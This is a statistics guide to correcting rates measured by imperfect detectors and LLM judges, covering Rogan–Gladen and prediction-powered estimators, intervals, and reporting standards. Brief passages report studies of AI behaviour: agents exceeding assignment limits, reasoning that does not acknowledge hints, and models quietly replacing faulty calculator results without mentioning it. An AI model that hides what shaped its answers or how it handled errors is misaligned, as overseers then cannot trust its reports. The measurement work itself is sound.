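Flags have two sources. The detector flags a share of the real cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the other outputs equal to one minus its specificity. So

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

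and solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

**prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).**

The corrected rate is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, divided by Youden's J. J is the proportion of real cases the detector flags minus the proportion of other outputs it flags. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a detector that flags both equally often, since its flags then carry no information.

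*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the formula to a scanner for security flaws in skills, the packages that people add to AI agents to extend what they can do. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills. The study also had a calibration set, meaning outputs with both a correct label and a detector verdict. In this set of 200 skills, the scanner caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones (0.825) and passed 129 of the 137 others (0.942). The corrected rate is

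(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265.

The correction is tiny because, at this prevalence, wrong flags (about 4.3% of all skills) nearly cancel missed flaws (about 4.6%). According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the errors cancel exactly when the prevalence is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 25% for this scanner. If only 5% of skills were vulnerable, the scanner would flag 9.7%, nearly twice the true rate.

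An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty of the calibration labels. Let f be the flagged rate among n outputs, π the corrected prevalence, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of calibration outputs with and without the behaviour. Then

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

If the scanner covered 10,000 skills, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00002, 0.00022 and 0.00016, and the 95% interval runs from 21% to 32%. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary cases to each proportion, much as the Wilson interval does, and here it gives the same range after rounding. If we ignored the uncertainty in the calibration labels, the interval would extend only about 1.1 percentage points on either side of the estimate. About 95% of the variance comes from the 200 labels,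 so scanning more skills would hardly narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labelled outputs between those without the behaviour (m₀) and those with it (m₁). When recall (Se) and specificity (Sp) are both high, the interval is shortest if m₀/m₁ is about (1/f − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)), where f is the flagged rate. For a detector with a flagged rate of 2%, a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.998, that means labelling about seven outputs without the behaviour for each one with it. They suggest labelling about ten of each first to get rough values for the formula.

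### Low sensitivity and few labels

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* caught 31% of admissions that a hint had influenced an answer, but it also flagged 11% of texts with no such admission. Its J is therefore only 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate by five points.

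| Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | −15% |
| 10% | −5% |
| 12% | 5% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 45% |

A corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the estimated false positive rate, and one mistake in a small calibration set can cause this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often four models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. On the film catalogue MovieLens, the raw rates from an LLM judge were between 0.6% and 2.7%. The human labels for MovieLens covered 43 titles, 40 in the catalogue and three absent from it. The judge's only error was labelling one of the 40 real titles absent, which set the estimated false positive rate at 2.5%. Three of the four models had raw rates below this, so their corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

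Some studies replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs of items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study reports a corrected rate of zero whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%. But the Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. If the true false positive rate were 1.1%, a flagged rate of 3% would imply a prevalence of 2.2%. The detector may therefore have flagged outputs even when the corrected rate is 0.0%. The study's intervals reflect this uncertainty because it recalculated each rate 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity.

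Correcting the measured rate of a rare behaviour requires an extremely precise estimate of specificity. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, even a specificity of 0.999 gives about as many false positives as real cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of crashes, avoided this problem by applying the correction only within a group of reports that had already produced a hit, where real cases were common. This makes the correction stable, but finding cases outside the group still requires a sample of the remaining reports.

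Another option is to use the corrected estimate only as a check on the uncorrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this. It first counts violations that a program can verify, then uses a judge for the rest, and corrects only the judge's part.

### What the formula does with a flagged rate of zero

If the flagged rate is zero, the numerator is specificity minus one. For any detector with a J above zero, the corrected rate is then zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, whatever the sensitivity. A clearly negative result suggests something is wrong. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 50 of 1,000 outputs even if the behaviour is absent. If it flags none, either the calibration set does not resemble the study's outputs or the flags are getting lost.

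Zhang and colleagues point out that, without human data, a detected rate of zero does not set an upper limit on the true rate. Once human labels have established the detector's recall, the recall-adjusted rule of three gives an upper limit.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, which shows how much depends on the detector's sensitivity. The test calculates the flagged rate that the detector would show if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for chance and for uncertainty in the calibration labels. The model passes if its flagged rate is below the result.

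Suppose the limit on prevalence is 2%, the detector runs on 1,000 outputs, false positives are negligible, and the recall estimate comes from 50 real cases. With a recall of 0.6, the expected flagged rate at the limit is 1.2% and the passing threshold is about 0.6%, so a rate of zero passes easily. With a recall of 0.1, the expected rate is 0.2% and the threshold is slightly below zero, so no result could pass. The test's normal approximation is rough for such small counts, but a direct calculation gives the same result, since at the limit a detector with this recall would flag nothing 13.5% of the time.

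When a detector's flagged rate is above zero, Zhang and colleagues show how much the corrected rate depends on the assumed recall and specificity. A flagged rate of 10% with a recall of 0.18 to 0.22 and a specificity of 0.95 to 1.00 implies a true rate of 29% to 56%. They call this range illustrative because they had not measured specificity and had measured recall on recurring types of defect, not individual conversations.

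### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It needs human labels for a random sample of the outputs under study, and adds the average error in that sample to the detector's overall rate:

**prevalence = flagged rate + (share of real cases in the sample − share of flagged outputs in the sample).**

Suppose the 200 labelled skills were a random sample of the collection. Of these, 63 were vulnerable, and the scanner flagged 60, 52 correctly and 8 wrongly. It therefore undercounted by 3 in 200, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the scanner's rate of 26.1% gives a corrected estimate of 27.6%.

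A refinement called PPI++ gives the detector less weight when it is less informative. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the authors prove that for yes-or-no labels, the best weight is equivalent in large samples to a simpler estimator that uses the share of real cases among flagged and unflagged outputs. With a large unlabelled set, it is essentially

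prevalence = flagged rate × precision + unflagged share × elusion rate.

For the skills, the corrected rate is 0.261 × 52/60 + 0.739 × 11/140, or 28.4%. Anyone who has already labelled samples of the flagged and unflagged outputs can use the same formula without labelling more.

| Method | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | 31.5% | 25% to 38% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 26.5% | 21% to 32% |
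| Prediction-powered inference | 27.6% | 23% to 32% |
| Precision and elusion rate | 28.4% | 24% to 33% |

All four estimates are compatible. The scanner narrows the interval by about a third at best, despite having a recall above 0.8.

Prediction-powered inference is preferable when the labels come from a random sample of the outputs whose rate is being estimated. Chen and colleagues prove that, under that condition and in large samples, it has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the detector is perfect. It also works when the detector flags nothing. The detector's average error is then the share of real cases in the labelled sample, so the estimate is the same as one made from the labels alone.

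The Rogan–Gladen estimator is preferable when the calibration set has a different share of real cases from the corpus, as a set of positive controls does. For example, the earlier detector of parasocial trust would flag 24.6% of a test set with a prevalence of 20% and, if its error rates stayed the same, 8.6% of a corpus with a prevalence of 1.6%. It overstates the rate in the test set by 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting 4.6 points from the corpus figure gives 4.0%, two and a half times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 1.6%, because its correction uses only the error rates.

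A detector adds more to the labels when its verdicts match them more closely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using with this method if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs and a flagged rate of 2%, a recall of 0.90 gives a squared correlation of 0.81, which makes the interval about 56% narrower than with labels alone. A recall of 0.30 gives a squared correlation of 0.26, and the interval is only 14% narrower. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15 human labels.

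### What studies of LLM judges have found

Most recent work on these corrections concerns LLM judges, but the mathematics applies to any detector with a yes-or-no verdict. The studies agree that intervals calculated from raw verdicts can have coverage close to zero. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval would contain the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels. The raw 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except near the prevalence at which false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports 0% coverage for naive intervals in its tests, and about 95% with a bias correction and a bootstrap.

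Raw scores can mislead even when they agree well with people's judgements. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". The risk is lower for yes-or-no scores but still present.

A valid interval may still be too wide to use. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, treating 10% of the votes as calibration labels and hiding the rest. Their 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Intervals from PPI++ and its equivalents were 27 to 30 points wide, with close to the intended coverage. This test is close to the worst case for dividing by J, because the judges were poor (J between 0.14 and 0.46) and each pair had fewer than 50 labels. On a similar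 task, Lee and colleagues obtained Rogan–Gladen intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

When a detector is mediocre, using human labels to correct its rate may be no better than ignoring the detector and estimating the rate directly from the labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of labels. On chatbot votes, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for correction to have the lower variance, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. Feng and colleagues similarly found that statistical power was much lower when a judge's error rates had to be estimated than when they were known exactly.

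### Two models with the same true rate

Suppose two models each show a behaviour in 4% of outputs, and a word list produces no false positives but has a recall of 0.9 on the first model and 0.3 on the second. The flagged rates are 3.6% and 1.2%, so the first model appears to show the behaviour three times as often. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant, and a larger sample would make it more so even though the true rates are equal.

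Dividing both models' detected rates by their average recall of 0.6 does not correct the comparison. The rates of 3.6% and 1.2% become 6.0% and 2.0%, so the ratio is still three and the gap grows from 2.4 percentage points to 4.0. Dividing each rate by that model's own recall, 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, gives 4% for both.

Word lists are likely to have unequal recall across models, because training changes a model's stock phrases. This apparently happened with the base model whose refusals a phrase list seemed to undercount. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* reports twelve models' acknowledgements of hints, as found by search patterns alone and by the patterns plus judges reading whatever the patterns missed. The last column below is the share of all acknowledgements found that the patterns caught, which is an upper limit on the patterns' recall if the hits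 are right.

| Model | Patterns alone | Patterns plus judges | Found by patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 0.56 |

Adding the judges cuts the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-Nano-9B from 54 points to 27 and moves GPT-OSS-120B from behind MiniMax-M2.5 to ahead of it. The right order is uncertain, because no one checked these hits against human labels and a third, stricter detector gives another ranking. A researcher who had only the patterns would have seen no sign of a problem.

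### Calibration labels from another model

Labelling outputs from every model is expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator can instead use a detector's error rates measured on one model to correct the results for others, if the detector's verdict depends only on whether the behaviour is present. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when that assumption fails.

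Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answer exam questions with known answers, and asked a judge model whether each one's reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted more than 60% of the wrong reasoning from each. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

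| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with one shared calibration set made a wrong answer much worse. The false positive rate cancels out of such a comparison, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Here J was about 0.38, so the correction multiplied the raw gap by about 2.6 and left it in the wrong direction. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but only PPI++ got the direction right, and its interval still excluded the true value.

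Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing labels, and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. On biology it clearly could not. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0), when the true difference was +0.3.

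Checking J requires labels for outputs from both models, which removes much of the saving. The check may still be worthwhile for a judge that will score the same models many times. There is less reason to expect this approach to work for word lists, because their results depend on exact wording, which often differs between models.

### Checking the difference between conditions

The same problem arises when researchers compare one model's behaviour under two prompts. Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (October 2026) studied it using questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. After the model's first answer, a neutral prompt asked it to reconsider, while other prompts applied pressure, for example by expressing confidence in its knowledge. An automatic scorer marked each response that made an unsupported claim.

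For one condition, the error in the flagged rate is

error = false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) − missed fraction × prevalence.

When two conditions are compared, the error in the measured difference is the difference between the errors in the two measured rates. A detector can therefore distort the comparison even if its error rates are the same in both conditions. If recall is 0.5 in both and there are no false positives, true rates of 10% and 4% appear as 5% and 2%, which halves the difference.

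Crayton first compared the scorer with another language model's labels on 288 responses, 48 from each of six conditions. The overall F1 was high, at 0.916, but the false positive rate was 1 in 38 in one condition and 7 in 21 in another. With so few responses, the variation could be due to chance, and a formal test did not rule that out.

To check the comparison directly, Crayton also took 300 combinations of a model and a question and had the reference model label the responses to each under four follow-up prompts.

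| Comparison with another prompt | Scorer's difference | Reference labels' difference | 95% interval for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model's knowledge, against neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 | −3.2 to +7.8 |
| Confidence plus a claim that the thing exists, against neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 | +2.1 to +11.8 |
| The same, against an instruction to assume it exists | −16.3 | −16.7 | −22.3 to −11.1 |

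In the first row, the scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the apparent effect of pressure could be zero. The other two differences kept their direction. Readers could not have worked out from the overall F1 which of the three results to trust.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen estimator separately to each condition in the second comparison gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Forty-eight labels per condition were too few to estimate the difference precisely. Labelling the matched responses themselves was much more informative, but it took 2,400 ratings, including a second model's labels for every response.

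Both reference raters were language models, so these results show that the scorer and the raters disagree, but not which is right. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of responses, and their estimates for the second comparison were 7.0 and 10.7 points. Human labels for some of the responses would have helped, especially for the first comparison, where changing seven of the 600 labels would eliminate the remaining difference.

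A direct check of this kind is also a sensible start for the two models with flagged rates of 3.6% and 1.2%. Labelling 250 random outputs from each would turn up about ten real cases per model. If the detector caught nine of the ten from the first model and three of the ten from the second, the Wilson intervals for recall would be 0.60 to 0.98 and 0.11 to 0.60, and the apparent threefold difference between the models would no longer be credible. For the second model, the labels alone would give a better estimate than the corrected flagged rate. Ten cases in 250 outputs would put its true rate between 2.2% and 7.2%, while correcting the flagged rate for recall would put it anywhere from 2% to 11%.

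## Reporting a detector's result

A detector's rate is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the detector works and how often it errs, and most papers leave out part of this. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers that had to decide whether model answers were correct. Of these, 61 used an automated judge, and only 14 of those 61 compared the judge with human judgements.

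| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The full rule and its version | A new rule can change the rate on the same outputs |
| The number of outputs, and of separate prompts or runs | Outputs from one prompt or run resemble one another |
| How many outputs the rule could apply to | This is the denominator of the rate |
| How many outputs ended early or failed | The behaviour might have come later |
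| Precision, its interval, and how many flags someone read | False alarms inflate the rate |
| Recall, its interval, and where the real cases came from | Recall on collected examples may not hold for the study's own outputs |
| The upper limit on prevalence, or a statement that there is none | A flagged rate of zero does not supply one by itself |

Published guidelines include parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers name the grading model, describe any changes to it, and state whether they compared it with another grader and on which items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, with intervals that account for several outputs per question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language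 Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of governments, recommends recording version numbers and the exact code, and keeping complete logs.

A company can change the model behind a name, so the name of an LLM judge may not identify a fixed version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during the study, so that a shift in the scores would reveal a change. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises validating the whole set-up again after a deliberate change of model.

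How someone measured recall can matter as much as the figure. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to look for faults such as broken tools in records of AI agents at work. One detector scanned 895 records, and people checked 167 of them. The detector had caught 9 of the 10 real faults in the checked records, but its reported recall is 0.74 (interval 0.42 to 1.00). People had checked a smaller share of the unflagged records than of the flagged ones, so the estimate counts the one missed fault as several to account for the unflagged records nobody read. The paper gives the numbers scanned and checked, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the weighted estimates, so readers can see where 0.74 came from.

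### An audit with a faulty calculator

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited the detectors that their own software runs on agent traces, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and which tools it called. Models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. When it did, it changed whole numbers by 1 or 2 or swapped two neighbouring digits, and it changed other numbers by 5%. The prompt told the models to use the calculator but did not warn them about the errors. The software recorded both the true and the returned result of every call, so the researchers could see when an error occurred and what the model did with it. After a pilot with six models and 30 problems, the main runs covered eight models, with up to 1,000 traces each.

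Three of the audited rules concern what a model does after an error:

- The verification rule flags a trace if the model sends the calculator an expression that it has already sent in an earlier step, ignoring differences in spacing.
- The propagation rule searches the next 30 steps for the true and the wrong value, and classes the error as used, replaced or undecidable.
- The quiet-replacement rule flags a replaced error if the model neither repeats the call nor writes any of 19 phrases that suggest it noticed a problem.

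In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy, and reached the right answer. The verification rule recorded no check, which was correct under the rule's definition.

Such silent corrections can make a verification rate very misleading. Mistral Large 3 quietly replaced the wrong value in 201 of the 237 errors that the propagation rule could decide, and used it in only 23. Yet it repeated a calculation in only 6 of the 660 traces that ran without a server error, which could suggest that it accepts whatever the calculator returns. Across the eight models, the quiet-replacement rule flagged between 10% and 85% of decidable errors.

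### Agreement with human review

One of the authors reviewed 90 pilot traces. On verification, the rule and the reviewer agreed in 67 of the 81 traces where a comparison was possible, or 83%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement was 76% here, because both the rule and the reviewer nearly always answered "no".

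The reviewer found real verification in 6 traces. The rule flagged 4 of these and wrongly flagged 12 others, mostly because it counts any repeated call as a check, even when the model is stuck in a loop. These counts from the paper give a precision of 0.25 (Wilson interval 0.10 to 0.49) and a recall of 0.67 (0.30 to 0.90). A rule that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewer on 93% of the traces.

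The reviewer had chosen the traces, partly based on what the detectors had flagged, and could see the automatic labels. Two other annotators therefore labelled 40 random pilot traces without seeing any labels. Their kappas with the verification rule were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was 0.29. People evidently disagree about what counts as verification, so errors in the rule may not explain all of the disagreement.

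To test the quiet-replacement rule, the same annotators judged 60 calculator errors from seven models, 30 that the rule had flagged and 30 that it had not. Precision was 87% and recall was 50% by annotator A's labels, compared with 75% and 71% by annotator B's. The rule flagged 1,020 of the 3,168 decidable errors, or 32%. Multiplying that rate by precision and dividing by recall gives a corrected rate of 56% with A's labels and 34% with B's.

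Most of that gap comes from the definition. Annotator A counted ten misses, but the rule deliberately excludes eight of them because the model had repeated the call. Without those eight, recall by A's labels is 83% and the corrected rate is also 34%. The match may be partly luck, since each annotator gave only about 50 usable labels and they agreed on 24 of the 42 errors that both could judge. The comparison still shows why a report should state the definition its labellers used.

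### One set of traces, two versions of a rule

In the pilot, the propagation rule could not decide 12 of the 17 errors that gpt-oss-20b encountered, because neither value reappeared in a form the rule could match. After reading traces, Adeniji and colleagues extended the rule to follow values inside longer expressions and values restated in prose. On the same traces, undecidable errors fell from 12 to 2 of 17 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 56 to 6 of 155 for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

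A propagation rate for gpt-oss-20b would have rested on five errors under the old rule and fifteen under the new one, even though the models had not changed. A reader who does not know which version was used therefore cannot tell how much evidence supports the rate. The revised rule agreed with the reviewer in all 19 comparable traces, but the authors call this agreement rate an upper bound because those traces had guided the revision.

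Comparing versions of a detector requires the original model outputs, because generating new ones adds variation. When gpt-oss-20b answered 432 questions twice under identical settings, it got 8% of them right one time and wrong the other.

Differences between studies can be much larger. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compares three figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges a hint: 39% from an earlier study, and 94.8% and 74.8% from two of the paper's own detectors. The earlier study also used different prompts and another version of the model, so the choice of detector does not explain the whole range. The paper recommends publishing the exact method, including the full prompts of any judge, and reporting the range of results from several detectors.

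### No repeated calculations in chemistry

In a second task, five of the models answered chemistry questions by looking up molecular energies and using the same faulty calculator to combine them. On arithmetic, three of these models had repeated between 41% and 70% of the calls that returned a wrong result. In chemistry, the models repeated none of the 278 such calls. The paper's abstract concludes that the models never re-checked the calculator on this task.

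The zero is good evidence that the models rarely sent the same expression again after an error, which is what the rule counted. On arithmetic, the rule flagged 774 repeated faulty calls from the five models, so it can fire and its flags reach the results. If the 278 errors were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of identical repeats below about 1.1%. The real limit is somewhat higher, because some errors came from the same question or trace. In one run elsewhere in the audit, Nemotron used none of 460 wrong values, which suggests a limit of 0.7%, but those values came from at most 30 traces. Counting traces instead of values raises the limit to about 10%.

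The chemistry result is much weaker evidence that the models never checked. A model that reordered the terms, or redid the sum in its own text, would have checked the calculator without repeating the call. Of the 260 errors that the propagation rule could decide, it classed 96 as cases where the model did not use the wrong result. In some of these the model may have checked in another way, and in others it may have replaced the result without saying so, or the rule may have been mistaken. Nobody labelled any chemistry traces, so the verification rule's recall there is unknown, and its zero sets no upper limit on how often the models checked by any method. Those 96 traces would be the best place to start looking for other kinds of check.

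A different measurement, which does not depend on repeated calls, better supports the claim that models trusted the calculator more in chemistry. They used the wrong value in 11% of decidable errors on arithmetic and 63% in chemistry. The paper claims only the direction of the change, because the chemistry problems involved harder numbers and a different kind of error.

### Outputs that the detector did not or could not check

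A zero should mean that the detector checked an output and did not find the behaviour. An output "could not be checked" if the detector ran but lacked information it needed, for example because the text broke off before the answer. It was "not checked" if nobody ran a detector for that behaviour. If software stores all three as 0, readers cannot tell them apart later.

If none of gpt-oss-20b's five decidable errors under the old rule had reached the answer, leaving out the twelve undecidable ones would give a rate of 0%, but the true share among all 17 could be anywhere from 0% to 71%. If only two of the 17 were undecidable and none of the rest had reached the answer, the true share could be at most 12%. *FACTWASH*'s tool labels undecidable outputs "uncheckable" and never counts them as passes.

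A default value can also hide missing data. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a program that extracted a model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and recorded 50 when it found no number. For one model, 980 of the 1,500 recorded values were this default, so an average of all 1,500 would mostly reflect the default rather than the model's stated confidence.

Counting failed server requests as wrong answers can make a model look far worse than it is. In the chemistry task without calculator errors, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% when those requests were counted and 97% on the traces the server handled properly. But leaving out unfinished runs can make a model look better than it is. Nemotron was right in 95% of the arithmetic traces that produced an answer and 83% of all traces, because 128 runs produced none. Whether an unfinished run is a failure depends on the question being studied,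 so a report should give both counts.

A detector can also leave part of an output unchecked. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* cut the models' reasoning to 4,000 characters before passing it to one group of judges, so those judges could not have found an acknowledgement that came later. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the grader's actual input along with its instructions and decision. The saved input would reveal such a cut.

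Guidelines alone do not ensure that researchers report these cases. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the 2015 version of STARD, a checklist for studies of medical tests, includes an item on how researchers handled missing test data. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 such studies in a radiology journal reported how they had handled indeterminate results.

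### Three report lines for a zero

Suppose a model answers 1,040 different questions that contain a misleading hint, and version 1.2 of a word list is used to search for admissions that the hint influenced the answer. The length limit cuts off 25 answers and a server error destroys 15. The word list flags none of the remaining 1,000. The claims the report can make depend on what is known about the word list's recall.

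If nobody has measured recall:

> Rule 1.2 detected no admissions in 1,000 complete answers. It could not check another 40 answers because 25 were cut off and 15 were lost. The rule's recall is unknown, so this result sets no upper limit on how often the model admits using the hint.

If the researchers have tested the rule on known cases only:

> Rule 1.2 detected no admissions in 1,000 complete answers and could not check another 40. It detected 24 of 40 known admissions by other models (recall 0.60, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.74). If its recall on this model is at least 0.45, at most about 0.7% of complete answers contain an admission.

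If someone has also read a random sample of the unflagged answers:

> Rule 1.2 detected no admissions in 1,000 complete answers and could not check another 40. One person read a random 300 of the 1,000 and found none. At most about 1.0% of complete answers contain an admission (95% limit).

The claim changes from "none detected" to a limit that holds under a stated condition, and then to a limit based on the model's own answers. The limit of 1.0% is higher than 0.7% but easier to defend, because it does not assume that this model words its admissions as other models do. It does assume that the reader recognises every admission. If the reader caught only 80% of real cases, as Mohl and colleagues cautiously assume people do, the limit would rise to about 1.3%.

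If the reader had found three admissions in the 300, the report should start with the prevalence: "About 1.0% of complete answers contain an admission (95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%). Rule 1.2 detected none of them."

The word "admission" appears in all of these lines because the rule and the reader looked for admissions. None of the lines puts a bound on how often the hint influenced an answer.

The limits also apply only to complete answers. If all 40 incomplete answers would have contained an admission, the upper limit for the full 1,040 would rise from 1.0% to 4.8%. Rerunning those 40 questions with a higher maximum length would narrow the range more than reading the other 700 complete answers.
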